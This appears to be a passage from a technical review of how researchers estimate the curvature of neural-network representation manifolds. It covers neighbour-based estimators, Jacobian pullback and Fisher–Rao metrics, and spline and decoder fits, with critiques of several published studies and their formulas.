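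On an evenly filled sheet, neighbourhoods overlap less as the dimension d increases. The regions that hold the 50 nearest neighbours of an activation and of its fifth-nearest neighbour overlap by about 80% if d = 2, 18% if d = 10 and 3% if d = 20. Shared points introduce the same errors into both tangent-space estimates, which cancels some of the noise when the two are compared. Less noise cancels in higher dimensions, so more of it appears as rotation.

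A fixed number of neighbours also covers a larger region where activations are sparse, though the effect is weaker in high dimensions. If the density falls by a factor of 1,000, the radius grows 32-fold in two dimensions but only 1.4-fold in 20. Since both estimators depend on the square of the distance, even a 1.4-fold increase would roughly double the estimates with no change in curvature. Kaslovsky and Meyer object to fixed counts because the right neighbourhood size depends on the intrinsic dimension, the curvature and the noise level, which often vary across a manifold.

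A control with random tangent spaces isn't enough to establish curvature. Two random 20-dimensional subspaces of the 2B model's 2,304-dimensional activation space have an average tangent variation of 0.99, so almost any real data will score lower. *A Gauge Theory of Superposition* (2026) ran a control of this type on Llama 3.2 3B, replacing the PCA directions of each cluster of activations with random ones, and the paper's measures of mismatch between clusters rose sharply. This shows that the local directions are related to each other, which would also be true on a noisy flat sheet. Detecting curvature requires a control that is flat but otherwise similar to the data.

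### A residual contrast without curvature

The local PCA residual has a bias that directly affects the comparison between 30 and 200 neighbours. PCA picks the directions that best fit the points it receives, and it can fit 30 points more closely than 200. An extreme case shows how large this bias can be. Suppose that h and its K neighbours form a cloud with no curved structure, drawn independently from a normal distribution with variance 1 in each of D coordinates, where D is much larger than K.

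1. Each point has a squared length of about D, and different points are nearly perpendicular.
2. Each difference between a neighbour and h therefore has a squared length of about 2D. Any two differences have a dot product of about D, because both contain −h.
3. The K-by-K matrix of these dot products has one eigenvalue of (K + 1)D and K − 1 eigenvalues of D. The total is 2KD.
4. The leading d eigenvalues add up to (K + d)D, which leaves a residual of

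   (K − d) / (2K)

With no curvature and a tangent dimension of 10, the residual is 0.33 at 30 neighbours and 0.48 at 200, a contrast of 0.14. The contrast is about 0.014d for tangent dimension d, so it doubles to 0.28 when d is 20.

The calculation assumes equal variance in all directions, which is not true of activations. It also assumes that the nearest neighbours behave like ordinary draws, which is reasonable only because all distances in such a cloud are nearly equal. It fixes d at 10, although TwoNN would return a much higher dimension for pure noise. So 0.14 is not an estimate of the bias in Gemma 2. Noise on a flat sheet can even have the opposite effect, because the noise's share of the variance shrinks as the neighbourhood grows. Replacing negative contrasts with zero then removes some of the values that would have offset the positive ones.

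Intrinsic dimension d alone can't explain the bias. If the contrast in Gemma 2 were always 0.014d, it would fall with d in the late layers, but it stays level. More plausibly, the contrast partly measures how much of the local variance is spread thinly over very many directions.

This alternative would also explain the link with sparse autoencoders. Zaher and colleagues cite an experiment in which Gao and colleagues trained autoencoders on normal noise with 768 coordinates. The exponent α was only 0.04, compared with about 0.26 for GPT-2 activations of similar dimension. Layers with more noise-like variance should therefore have a lower α, and by the calculation above they can also have a higher residual contrast. Zaher and colleagues treat noise as flat data that affects autoencoders only through its high dimension, but their curvature estimator may not cleanly separate curvature from high-dimensional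 noise.

Two changes to the analysis would help to tell curvature from noise. The first is to measure the residual on neighbours that PCA did not use. For the normal cloud, this gives 0.52 at 30 neighbours and 0.50 at 200, so the false contrast disappears. The second is to run the estimators on normally distributed points with the same covariance as each layer, as Ansuini and colleagues did for intrinsic dimension. If the contrast for these flat clouds also rose through the early layers and then levelled off, curvature would not be needed to explain the profile of the real activations.

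## Metrics pulled back through network Jacobians

Neighbour-based methods infer a surface from scattered points, which causes much of their error. If the inputs vary continuously, an analyst can differentiate the network instead. The first derivatives give the exact tangent space at a single activation and define a metric that determines the intrinsic curvature.

### Lengths, angles and areas

Let J be the Jacobian at x of a network's map f from d input coordinates to an activation. A small step v in the input moves the activation by Jv, and the squared length of this movement is

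|Jv|² = vᵀJᵀJv = vᵀGv

where G = JᵀJ is the pullback metric. A diagonal entry of G is the squared sensitivity of the activation to one coordinate. An off-diagonal entry is zero if two coordinates move the activation in perpendicular directions. Three formulas cover most uses:

- A path x(t) has length ∫ √(ẋᵀGẋ) dt, where ẋ is its velocity.
- The cosine of the angle between steps u and v is uᵀGv / √(uᵀGu · vᵀGv).
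- The map magnifies small areas, or volumes if d is greater than two, by a factor of √det G.

*A singular Riemannian geometry approach to Deep Neural Networks I. Theoretical foundations* (Benfenati and Marta, 2022) illustrates this with two familiar metrics. In polar coordinates (r, θ) on a flat plane, G has diagonal entries 1 and r², because the same small change in angle moves a point farther when r is larger. On a unit sphere, with θ the angle from the pole and longitude as the other coordinate, the entries are 1 and sin²θ.

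### From the metric to intrinsic curvature

Both of these metrics vary from place to place, but only the sphere is curved. To tell them apart, one has to differentiate G twice. The first step gives the Christoffel symbols, which describe how the coordinate grid stretches and turns:

Γᵏᵢⱼ = ½ Σₗ Gᵏˡ (∂ᵢGⱼₗ + ∂ⱼGᵢₗ − ∂ₗGᵢⱼ)

Here Gᵏˡ is an entry of the inverse of G, and ∂ᵢ is the derivative along coordinate i. The symbols are non-zero even for polar coordinates in a flat plane, so they don't measure curvature by themselves. The second step combines them into the Riemann tensor:

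Rᵏₗᵢⱼ = ∂ᵢΓᵏⱼₗ − ∂ⱼΓᵏᵢₗ + Σₘ (ΓᵏᵢₘΓᵐⱼₗ − ΓᵏⱼₘΓᵐᵢₗ)

This describes how much an arrow turns when one carries it around a tiny loop without rotating it along the way. On a flat surface it returns unchanged, whatever the coordinates. The Ricci scalar (the scalar curvature introduced earlier) sums the tensor into a single number:

R = Σ Gˡʲ Rⁱₗᵢⱼ

The scalar curvature R is positive where a small ball has less volume than a ball of the same radius in flat space, and negative where it has more. For a two-dimensional metric with diagonal entries 1 and F², where F depends only on the first coordinate, the Gaussian curvature is K = −F″/F, and R = 2K. For example, the plane in polar coordinates has F = r, which gives K = 0, and the unit sphere has F = sin θ, which gives K = 1.

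The second derivatives of f offer a shortcut. Amari, Karakida and Oizumi (2018), in *Statistical Neurodynamics of Deep Networks*, split each of them into a part along the manifold, which corresponds to the Christoffel symbols, and a perpendicular part, which is the extrinsic curvature. With two coordinates x and y, Gauss's formula then gives

K = (fₓₓ · fᵧᵧ − |fₓᵧ|²) / det G

using only the perpendicular parts of the second derivatives. Differentiating a network can therefore give both kinds of curvature.

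### A ridge with no Gaussian curvature

Consider a map that copies two inputs and adds one nonlinear coordinate that depends on their sum:

(x, y) → (x, y, φ(x + y))

The columns of J are (1, 0, φ′) and (0, 1, φ′), so G has diagonal entries 1 + φ′², off-diagonal entries φ′², and determinant 1 + 2φ′².

To find the bend, walk straight across the ridge, in the direction in which x and y increase equally. After a distance t in the input plane, x + y has grown by √2 t, so the path has slope √2 φ′ and second derivative 2φ″. Its curvature, which is one of the surface's two principal curvatures, is

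2φ″ / (1 + 2φ′²)^(3/2)

The other principal curvature is zero because the surface is straight along the ridge, so the Gaussian curvature is also zero. Gauss's formula gives the same result, because all three second derivatives equal (0, 0, φ″) and the two terms in the numerator cancel. The surface is a corrugated sheet, which one can flatten without stretching.

Suppose that φ is tanh, an S-shaped function common in neural networks. Where x + y = 0, the map magnifies area by 1.73, but the principal curvature is zero. Where x + y = 1, it magnifies area by only 1.16, but the principal curvature has magnitude 0.81. Strong magnification therefore does not imply bending, and uneven magnification does not imply intrinsic curvature. This matters for the experiments below, most of which report magnification.

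### One hidden layer

Zavatone-Veth, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Neural networks learn to magnify areas near decision boundaries*, worked out the geometry of a network with one hidden layer. Unit j has the activation φ(wⱼ · x + bⱼ), where wⱼ is its weight vector and bⱼ its bias. With two inputs, let Mⱼₖ be the signed area of the parallelogram spanned by the weight vectors of units j and k. Ignoring an overall scale, the Ricci scalar satisfies

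(det G)² R = −Σ Mⱼₖ² Mᵢⱼ Mᵢₖ (φ′ᵢ)² φ′ⱼφ″ⱼ φ′ₖφ″ₖ

with the sum running over all triples of units. A triple contributes only if units j and k both respond nonlinearly and all three weight vectors point in different directions. In the ridge example only one coordinate is nonlinear, so every term vanishes. With just two hidden units there are no triples, so R is zero everywhere, because the two activations are merely new coordinates on a plane.

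The published formula has an extra factor of 3, which apparently comes from a sign error in the Riemann tensor. For example, if three hidden units have activations √x, √y and √(1 − x − y), their squares add up to 1, so the activations lie on a sphere of radius 1. The scalar curvature R must then be 2, but the published formula gives 6. The paper's curvature formula for very wide networks is also three times too large. The extra factor does not change the sign of the curvature or where it is strong.

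In the limit of infinite width, the magnification and curvature of a network with random normally distributed weights depend only on the input's distance from the origin, so they are unrelated to any task that doesn't depend on that distance. But the geometry is not flat. For example, with two input dimensions, the error function as the activation function, and weights and biases of variance 1, the corrected formula gives a curvature R of 0 at the origin, −0.94 at distance 1 and −2.5 at distance 2. Negative curvature in a trained network may therefore have been present before training.

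Amari and colleagues concluded earlier that random layers stretch the input equally in all directions. Zavatone-Veth and colleagues' metric adds a term for movement towards or away from the origin, and this term contributes to the curvature.

### What training did to area and curvature

To see how training breaks the symmetry, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues trained small networks with 5, 20 or 250 hidden units on 400 random points in a square, labelled by whether they lay above the wave y = 0.6 sin(7x − 1). They calculated magnification and the Ricci scalar on a grid of 1,600 points. Before training, the magnification had no clear relation to the wave. Afterwards it was highest near the decision boundary, especially around the wave's peaks. The Ricci scalar also acquired some structure related to the task, but the researchers found its pattern harder to interpret.

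They measured only magnification in larger networks. One had 2,000 hidden units and classified 784-pixel images of handwritten digits. With d = 784 input dimensions, its Riemann tensor has d²(d² − 1)/12 independent entries, about 31 billion, for each image. Along a straight line from a picture of a 7 to a picture of a 6, training raised the magnification in the middle, near the decision boundary, relative to the ends.

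A ResNet-34 with 92% test accuracy on CIFAR-10 behaved similarly, and the contrast grew from block to block. Magnification also rose near an incorrect boundary, where the network mistook a plane for a ship, but showed no such pattern between three correctly classified frogs. This supports the link between magnification and the network's own boundaries, but does not show that magnification improves accuracy. Volume is also a coarse summary in so many dimensions. Stretching each of 784 directions by 1% multiplies the volume by about 2,400, so a large change may involve no direction that matters for the decision.

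The researchers also trained two networks on unlabeled CIFAR-10 images, one with Barlow Twins and one with SimCLR. Magnification again peaked near the boundaries of a classifier trained on the Barlow Twins features, but it dipped near the boundaries for SimCLR. They suspect that ordinary distance is inappropriate for SimCLR, which compares features only after scaling them to length 1. If so, SimCLR's opposite result comes from the choice of metric.

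Zavatone-Veth and colleagues found that general-purpose automatic differentiation consistently overestimated the Ricci scalar, so they withdrew the curvature results of an earlier workshop paper. The magnification results remained valid. Curvature is more sensitive to numerical error because computing it requires further derivatives and division by the square of det G, which can be tiny.

### Task variables as coordinates

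Two studies from late 2025 chose the coordinates to be the variables that define the task. Pellegrino and Chadwick (2025), in *RNNs perform task computations by dynamically warping neural representations*, studied recurrent networks, whose state x changes over time in response to an input u(t). They pulled the state space back to the input variables and time. The sensitivity a of the state to an input variable κ obeys its own equation,

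ȧ = (Wφ′(x) − I)a + B du/dκ, with a = 0 at the start

where W holds the recurrent weights and B the input weights. Solving this alongside the network gives one column of the Jacobian, and the state's velocity gives the column for time. If the inputs have m variables, the states form a manifold of at most m + 1 dimensions.

For a decision task, they computed only the metric. The network received two noisy inputs and a cue, and had to report the sign of the input the cue selected. At first, the metric's entries for the two inputs were similar. By decision time, the entry for the irrelevant input had shrunk considerably. The entry for time was near zero because the network had almost settled.

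Curvature was also computed for a network trained on a memory task, in which it saw two angles in turn and had to reproduce them after a delay. During the delay, the network's states formed a torus with one loop for each angle. The torus had positive Gaussian curvature in some places and negative in others. Because the Gaussian curvature of any smooth torus averages to zero over its area, this shows only that the torus was not flat. The metric was more informative, showing that during recall the network compressed the loop for whichever angle it was not currently reproducing.

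In *Emergent Riemannian geometry over learning discrete computations on continuous manifolds*, Brandon, Chadwick and Pellegrino (2025) studied feedforward networks that take two angles as input, each given by its cosine and sine. The networks had to output 1 if exactly one angle lay between 0 and 180 degrees. They pulled the metrics of the hidden layer and the output back to the two angles, and computed the Gaussian curvature of the hidden layer's metric.

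With four hidden neurons, the trained network made almost no use of the cosines, which are irrelevant to the task. The hidden layer stretched the torus near the boundaries at 0 and 180 degrees and compressed it near the class centres at 90 and 270 degrees. The output metric instead followed the boundaries of the logical function. Comparing the two layers thus distinguished the step that turns the angles into yes-or-no values from the step that combines those values.

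Brandon and colleagues write the hidden layer's curvature as a fraction with cos⁴θ₁ cos⁴θ₂ in the denominator, and conclude that it diverges where either cosine is zero, at the class centres. But the numerator shrinks there too, so the zero denominator doesn't by itself show that the curvature diverges. If the network ignored the cosines, the two sines would be another pair of coordinates for the same surface, and its curvature would approach a finite value at the class centres. The angles would fail as coordinates at those points, because the circle folds back on itself there.

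In a real network, small leftover cosine weights round off the fold. If these weights have size ε, the curvature at the fold is roughly proportional to 1/ε², so halving them quadruples the peak. Peak height therefore mostly reflects how small the network's weights on the irrelevant inputs are.

Among networks with 100 hidden neurons, those that started from small weights had peaks of positive curvature at the class centres and gave correct answers for a region of the torus left out of training. Those that started from large weights were mostly flat and failed on that region. Ignoring the cosines would produce both the peaks and the better generalisation, so the curvature is not necessarily what improves generalisation.

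Adding noise to the angles during training lowered the curvature at the class centres, eventually below zero. Brandon and colleagues also plot an average curvature that becomes more negative with noise. The area-weighted average over a smooth torus is always zero, so theirs must use a different weighting or cover only part of the torus.

### Pulling a decoder back to image features

The same construction also gives a metric on a network's intermediate activations, with length measured in the network's output space. *Task-Induced Riemannian Metrics for Vision Transformer Feature Spaces* (Bond, Özlü and colleagues, 2026) pulls metrics on outputs such as depth maps and camera positions back to the features of vision transformers. Two sets of features are close under this metric if they lead to similar outputs, even if the features differ a lot.

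The researchers computed only the metric and did not assume that the features lie on a manifold. A typical feature map has 257 tokens with 768 numbers each, so the full metric matrix would have about 4 × 10¹⁰ entries. They instead multiplied vectors by J and by its transpose, around 140 times each, which is enough to estimate the 20 most sensitive directions and their share of the total sensitivity. That share was about 96% for depth maps from Depth Anything V2, but only 33% for the summary vector of DINOv2.

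The best-known use of pulled-back metrics is deciding which tokens to discard to save computation. When half the tokens were removed, choosing them by the metric added 25% less depth error than choosing them by a standard similarity-based method. This shows that the metric contains useful information about the output, but it gives no evidence about curvature, because the metric measures sensitivity, which is a first-derivative property.

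### The Fisher–Rao metric

A language model outputs a probability for each possible next token. Straight-line distance is a poor way to compare these probabilities, and the standard alternative is the Fisher–Rao metric. Chentsov proved that it is the only metric on probability distributions, up to scale, that is unchanged by transformations that preserve statistical information.

Let p be the vector of probabilities and J the Jacobian of the logits, the scores that the model converts into probabilities, with respect to an activation. The pullback is then

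G = Jᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)J

For a small change v in the activation, vᵀGv is the variance of the resulting logit changes, with each token weighted by its probability. A change that raises all logits equally has zero length, as it should, because it doesn't change the probabilities. *FishBack* (2026) shows that half of vᵀGv approximates the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predictions before and after the change. With two possible tokens, the same change in the logits is about five times as long when the probabilities are 50% and 50% as when they are 99% and 1%.

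The Fisher–Rao metric measures how far the prediction moves when the activation changes. Pulling a hidden layer back to the inputs instead gives a metric for how far the activation moves when the input changes. The two metrics can assign different curvatures to the same points.

For example, let the activations fill a plane with coordinates h₁ and h₂, and let the logits of three tokens be h₁, h₂ and 0. The plane has no curvature under ordinary distance. If the tokens have probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, mapping each activation to the point (2√p₁, 2√p₂, 2√p₃) preserves the lengths of curves under the Fisher–Rao metric. These points lie on a sphere of radius 2 because the probabilities add up to 1, so the plane has a Gaussian curvature of ¼ under this metric.

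Conversely, a manifold can have positive curvature under ordinary distance but be flat under the Fisher–Rao metric. Suppose the activations lie on a patch of a sphere, and the four possible tokens encode two independent yes-or-no choices, one depending on latitude and the other on longitude. The Fisher–Rao metric is then the sum of a part for each choice, so it is flat.

One advantage of the Fisher–Rao metric is that it does not depend on how the model stores its information. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) points out that different activation geometries can produce the same behaviour. For instance, stretching a layer's activations along one axis and undoing the stretch in the next layer turns a sphere into an ellipsoid but leaves every prediction unchanged. The Fisher–Rao metric also has a natural unit, which activations lack.

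A metric based only on the next-token prediction may ignore much of the activation. *A Markov Categorical Framework for Language Modeling* (2025) proves that, in a model's final layer, the Fisher–Rao distance between two activations is at most a constant times their straight-line distance. There is no such bound in the other direction, so activations far apart can give nearly the same prediction. In earlier layers, attention can also carry information from an activation to later tokens without affecting the next one, and the metric assigns zero length to changes in that information.

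The choice of metric depends on the question. Zaher and colleagues used Euclidean distance partly because sparse autoencoders minimise squared Euclidean error. That makes sense for predicting reconstruction error, but their results don't show how curved the same activations are when distance is measured by changes in the model's predictions.

### Creases in ReLU networks

The curvature formulas require a smooth map, but networks that use ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, are piecewise linear. As in the ResNet and VGG classifiers above, the curvature is zero inside each linear region, and all the bending occurs at the boundaries between regions.

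A single crease has no intrinsic curvature either, because one can unfold it flat like a sheet of paper. In two dimensions, intrinsic curvature appears only at corners where creases meet. For example, let the height of a surface be ReLU(x) + ReLU(y). Four flat pieces meet at the origin, with angles of 60, 90, 90 and 90 degrees. These add up to 330 degrees, 30 less than on a flat sheet, and all the surface's Gaussian curvature is at the origin. Automatic differentiation at randomly chosen inputs would almost certainly miss the origin and return zero curvature at every input.

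Zavatone-Veth and colleagues replaced ReLU with GELU, a smooth function of similar shape, in most of their image networks. Magnification followed the same pattern with both. Smoothing spreads the curvature of a corner over a small patch, but the total stays close to the missing angle, so halving the patch's width roughly quadruples the peak curvature. The peak in a smoothed network therefore depends on the activation function as well as on what the network has learned, so the total over a region is safer to compare.

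### Lost directions

The Christoffel symbols use the inverse of G, which exists only if J has full column rank, meaning that every direction of movement in the input changes the activation. A layer with fewer units than the input has dimensions can't satisfy this. The ResNet-34 maps 3,072 pixel values to 512 features, so at least 2,560 independent directions at every image have zero length. In the recurrent networks, the time direction also has zero length once the state stops changing.

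Benfenati and Marta show that, under suitable conditions, treating all inputs joined by paths of zero length as a single point turns such a metric into an ordinary one on a smooth manifold. The merged inputs all produce the same output. Zavatone-Veth and colleagues used this idea to calculate volumes for the ResNet, taking the square root of the product of only the non-zero eigenvalues of G. They left curvature for future work because it is hard to calculate in this case.

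The requirement is weaker if one already knows the manifold. G then only has to give a positive length to directions along the manifold, as *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* notes for the Fisher metric. Directions to which G gives almost zero length still cause numerical trouble. The smallest eigenvalues in the digit network kept shrinking during training, and with more training some could fall below 10⁻³²⁰, close to the smallest number that standard double-precision arithmetic can store.

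### Inputs that stay on the data

Differentiating the network works without densely sampled data, but the input coordinates must stay on the data manifold. The angles in the task studies meet this condition exactly, because every pair of angles is a valid input.

As with the near-copies in the quadratic fits, most small pixel changes take an image off the manifold of natural images, so a metric on all 3,072 pixel values mainly describes the network's response to images that never occur. Straight lines between images also leave the manifold, since the midpoint between a horse and a frog is just the two pictures superimposed. Zavatone-Veth and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and also tested ambiguous digits produced by a generative model. Magnification was higher on average for these than for ordinary digits, which suggests that the effect isn't only an artefact of blending pixels.

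### Cost in language models

Zaher and colleagues did not compute the pullback metric for Gemma 2 because evaluating the Jacobian at every activation takes a lot of computation. In the 2B model, forming the Jacobian requires one product with a vector for each of the 2,304 activation coordinates, or about 3 billion products for their 50,000 activations in each of 26 layers. The metric at one activation would have 5.3 million entries, and the Riemann tensor about 2.3 trillion independent ones. Memory can also run out in much smaller networks. The volume calculation for a single image in a ResNet-50 needed more than 80 gigabytes.

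Most of this computation comes from treating every activation coordinate as a direction of the manifold. On a manifold with 20 coordinates, the Riemann tensor has 13,300 independent entries. With two coordinates, Gauss's formula needs only two first derivatives and three second derivatives of the activation, which are feasible to compute even in a large model.

Finding the coordinates is harder, because text has no intermediate points. One can interpolate between two token vectors, such as those for "Tuesday" and "Wednesday", but the model was not trained on such inputs. Researchers usually fit a smooth curve or a decoder to the activations for known values instead, but differentiating it gives the curvature of the fit, which may differ from that of the manifold.

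## Curves and surfaces fitted to a known variable

For text, the known variable might be a date or a count. An analyst fits a smooth function f from its values to the activations and differentiates f instead of the network. If f depends on a single variable t, the curvature at f(t) is

κ = |f″⊥| / |f′|²

where f″⊥ is the part of the second derivative perpendicular to the curve. The parallel part only reflects changes of speed. For example, f(t) = (t², 0) has a second derivative of 2, but for positive t it traces a straight line, so its curvature is zero.

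A quadratic fit uses only the neighbours of one activation, whereas this function is fitted to all the activations and gives a curvature for every value of t. But its shape between data points depends on the kind of function the analyst chose.

### Splines through average activations

The simplest choice is a cubic spline, a chain of cubic polynomials whose slopes and second derivatives match where they meet. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. They reduced the layer 28 activations to 64 principal components, averaged them over questions with the same answer, and fitted a spline to the averages. They also fitted a curve to the model's output probabilities.

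Distances along the two curves had a correlation of 0.99 for weekdays, 0.89 for months, and 0.999 for both letters and ages. Straight-line distances between the average activations correlated less well with distances along the output curve, at 0.89 for weekdays, 0.53 for months, 0.71 for letters and 0.36 for ages. This means the averages don't lie evenly along a straight line, but the correlations don't measure how sharply the curve bends, because straightening a curve leaves distances along it unchanged. The very high correlations for letters and ages are unsurprising, because any two open curves that pass through the same items in the same order, with fairly even steps, have nearly proportional distances along them.

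A better test of the spline is whether points between the averages produce sensible predictions from the model. When Wurgaft and colleagues moved an activation along the weekday curve, the prediction passed through the days in order, but when they moved it along a straight line between the same endpoints, the prediction jumped between nonadjacent days.

They did not calculate a curvature, but integrating κ along the spline would give the total angle it turns through. Any closed curve turns through at least 360 degrees, and a smooth curve turns at least as much as a polygon through points on it. If the seven weekday averages were unrelated, the polygon would turn the usual 120 degrees at each, or 840 degrees in total. A total close to 360 degrees would therefore be evidence for a circle, while 840 degrees or more would suggest that the analyst imposed the cyclic order.

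### The character-count curve in Claude 3.5 Haiku

A character count provides many more points to fit than the days of the week. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in fixed-width text. They removed the line breaks from a collection of prose and inserted new ones at widths from 15 to 150 characters. For each count from 1 to 150 characters since the last line break, they averaged the layer-2 activations of all tokens at that count.

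Six principal components capture 95% of the variance of these 150 averages. The averages form a twisting curve that resembles a helix in the first three components and a more complicated twist in the next three. A linear regression on the activations after layer 1 still predicts the count with an R² of 0.985. The fit requires only one direction in which the curve advances steadily, and a helix has one along its axis even though it bends everywhere.

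Gurnee and colleagues explain the bending as a compromise. Placing 150 counts on a straight line would require either very long activations or very small gaps between counts. Giving each count its own perpendicular direction would use up 150 dimensions. A curve that ripples through a few dimensions keeps neighbouring counts apart while avoiding both problems. In the first layer, each attention head's output lies nearly on a straight line, and the model forms the curve by summing these outputs.

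They call the curvature high but don't give a value. Like the earlier curve with 200 sine and cosine coordinates, the character-count curve could look very twisted without having any tight bends. If the earlier curve had only the first six of those coordinates, its curvature times its distance from the mean would be 1.22, compared with 1 for a circle, but it would turn through about 950 degrees in one circuit, compared with 360 for a circle.

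The model uses the position on the curve. When the researchers replaced the average for one count with the average for another, only within the six-dimensional subspace, the predicted line break changed accordingly.

### What averaging removes and what it hides

If the part of each activation that is unrelated to the count varies independently between tokens, averaging n activations shrinks that part by a factor of √n. In the earlier example of a circle of radius 10, with points 0.2 apart, noise displacements of 0.4 raised the turning angle from 1.1 degrees to 109. Replacing each point with an average of 10,000 activations would reduce the angle to about 3 degrees. The Menger curvature would still be 0.26 instead of 0.10, so the analyst also has to smooth the curve.

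Averaging can also remove real bends. Classifiers that Gurnee and colleagues trained to read the character count after layer 1 were off by about 5 characters, which they take as a sign of noise in the model's own count. If so, tokens with a true count of 60 are scattered along the curve around 60, and averaging them blurs that stretch. If the scatter is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5 characters, a ripple that repeats every 50 characters keeps 82% of its amplitude, compared with 45% for one that repeats every 25 and 11% for one that repeats every 15. Six components may be enough partly because averaging has erased the finer ripples.

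The average can also combine several different curves. Some of the model's features for the count also depend on line width, so the same count may occupy different places in wide and narrow text. Two arcs that bend in opposite directions can average to a straight line. Fitting a separate curve for each line width would show whether this matters.

Averages can also define surfaces. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.2 random numbers from normal distributions and averaged its activations for different means and standard deviations. They describe the resulting surface as substantially curved but did not measure its curvature. They found that adding a curve for the mean to a curve for the standard deviation doesn't reproduce the surface. This shows that the two variables interact, but it doesn't establish that the surface is curved, because position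 on a flat plane in polar coordinates also isn't the sum of a function of radius and a function of angle.

### Decoders with a chosen topology

A neural network can take the place of the spline. A variational autoencoder (VAE) has an encoder that compresses each data point into a few latent variables and a decoder that reconstructs the point from them. Acosta, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Extrinsic Curvature in Neural Manifolds*, use the decoder as f:

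1. Decide whether the data form a ring, a sphere or a torus. Persistent homology, a method that detects holes in a cloud of points, can help with this.
2. Train a VAE whose latent variables lie on that shape. If the true position is known, an extra penalty ties the latent variables to it.
3. Differentiate the decoder twice to obtain the pullback metric G, its Christoffel symbols Γ, and the mean curvature vector

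   H = (1/d) Σ Gⁱʲ (∂ᵢ∂ⱼf − Σₖ Γᵏᵢⱼ ∂ₖf)

The Christoffel term removes the part of the second derivative that lies along the manifold. On a circle or sphere of radius r, the mean curvature vector H has length 1/r. H is zero on a saddle whose principal curvatures are equal and opposite, so a surface with zero mean curvature is not necessarily flat, though the mean absolute principal curvature (MAPC) would detect this saddle.

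The published formula divides by the number of neurons instead of d, although the worked examples for circles, spheres and tori correctly divide by d. Taken literally, the formula would give a lower curvature whenever silent neurons were added, as MAPC does. The derivation also sets the Christoffel term to zero for rings, which is more worrying because it is right only if the decoder moves along the ring at constant speed. Omitting the term for the line (t², 0) would give a curvature of 1/(2t²) instead of zero. If the software also omits it, comparing its results with a "true" curvature from the same formula would not reveal the mistake.

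When the true position is unknown, the latent angle has no fixed meaning, because a VAE may stretch some parts of the circle and squeeze others. In that case, Acosta and colleagues plot the length of H against distance along the manifold from a reference point, a distance that doesn't depend on the choice of latent variables.

They tested the method on circles, spheres and tori with added bumps. For circles, they used noise of up to 12% of the radius, and trained the VAE five times at each noise level. They measured the error as

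∫ |H − Ĥ|² / ∫ (|H|² + |Ĥ|²)

where Ĥ is the estimate. It ranged from 0.5% to 5%, which sounds better than it is, because the formula squares the differences. An error of 5% corresponds to a typical difference of about 32% between the estimated and true curvature, and an error of 0.5% to about 10%. The number of neurons, from 3 to 25, made little difference. But the bumpy circle stayed in a plane, so the extra neurons added only noise and no new directions of bending.

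The method was also applied to place cells, neurons in the hippocampus that fire when an animal is in a particular location. In a simulation with three cells, the curvature was highest between the locations where neighbouring cells fired most. In a recording of 12 cells from a rat on a circular track, one of the largest peaks instead coincided with the firing of the most active cell. When a cell fires alone, the curve runs out along that cell's axis and back, so it bends most sharply where the cell fires most. Broad, overlapping responses can put the sharpest bend elsewhere. Because both patterns are plausible, the match with expectations is weak evidence that the curvature is accurate, and the recordings have no known curvature to compare it with.

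### A normalizing flow for the visual cortex

A normalizing flow is an invertible network that maps data to latent variables with a simple distribution. In *Characterizing Neural Manifolds' Properties and Curvatures using Normalizing Flows*, Bouss, Nestler and colleagues (2025) trained one on recordings from the visual cortex of resting macaques. Their main recording has 774 channels, sampled 100 times a second for 22.7 minutes and rescaled to unit variance. They modeled the latent variables as a mixture of four normal distributions and treated each component as a separate ten-dimensional manifold. An extra term in the training objective concentrated the important variation in the leading latent variables.

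To get the curvature, they approximated the map from latent variables z to data x with a quadratic function for each component:

x ≈ c + Σ Bᵢzᵢ + ½ Σ Aᵢⱼzᵢzⱼ

The vectors Bᵢ span the tangent space at z = 0. Using only the parts of the vectors Aᵢⱼ perpendicular to the tangent space, the sectional curvature for latent variables i and j is

(Aᵢᵢ · Aⱼⱼ − |Aᵢⱼ|²) / (Gᵢᵢ Gⱼⱼ − Gᵢⱼ²)

which is Gauss's formula applied to a two-dimensional slice. The researchers found these values:

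| Component | Most active when | Scalar curvature |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rarely; mainly eyes closed | −0.052 |
| 2 | Rarely | −0.011 |
| 3 | Eyes closed | −0.012 |
| 4 | Eyes open | −0.097 |

Components 1 and 4 had mostly negative sectional curvatures, like a saddle, while components 2 and 3 had a mix of weak positive and negative values. The paper's introduction says that the components most closely tied to behaviour lie on flatter manifolds, but component 4, which tracks open eyes, is the most curved.

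The size of these numbers is ambiguous. In ten dimensions, the scalar curvature is the sum of sectional curvatures over 90 ordered pairs of perpendicular directions. Bouss and colleagues give a formula for this sum but also describe the result as an average. For component 4, the average sectional curvature could therefore be −0.097 or about −0.001. With 774 channels of unit variance, a typical point is about 28 units from the mean. Multiplying by the square of this distance gives −75 in the first case, an extremely tight saddle, and −0.8 in the second, a moderate one. (This is a rough comparison, since part of the variance lies outside the manifold.)

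The negative sign may also be partly an artefact. Suppose the manifold is flat and the fitted Aᵢⱼ are just independent errors. The product Aᵢᵢ · Aⱼⱼ then averages to zero, but −|Aᵢⱼ|² is never positive, so a flat manifold appears slightly saddle-shaped. Applying the whole procedure to samples from a flat mixture of normal distributions would show how much of the measured curvature comes from this bias.

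The quadratic approximation also smooths the manifold. For normally distributed latent variables, its second derivatives equal the flow's second derivatives averaged over the whole component. If a height varies as cos z and z has variance 1, the true second derivative at the centre is −1, but the fit gives −0.61. For cos 2z the true value is −4 and the fit gives −0.54, so the more sharply curved function gets the flatter fit. The researchers checked the approximation by comparing statistics such as covariances and higher-order correlations, which doesn't directly test the second derivatives.

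### Tangent rotation per unit of distance

Lee and Park offer a measure that avoids both the cancellation in mean curvature and the dependence on latent coordinates. Let T be the matrix that projects any vector onto the tangent space, T = JG⁻¹Jᵀ, where J is the decoder's Jacobian. Their extrinsic curvature is

½ Σ (G⁻¹)ᵢⱼ Tr(∂ᵢT ∂ⱼT)

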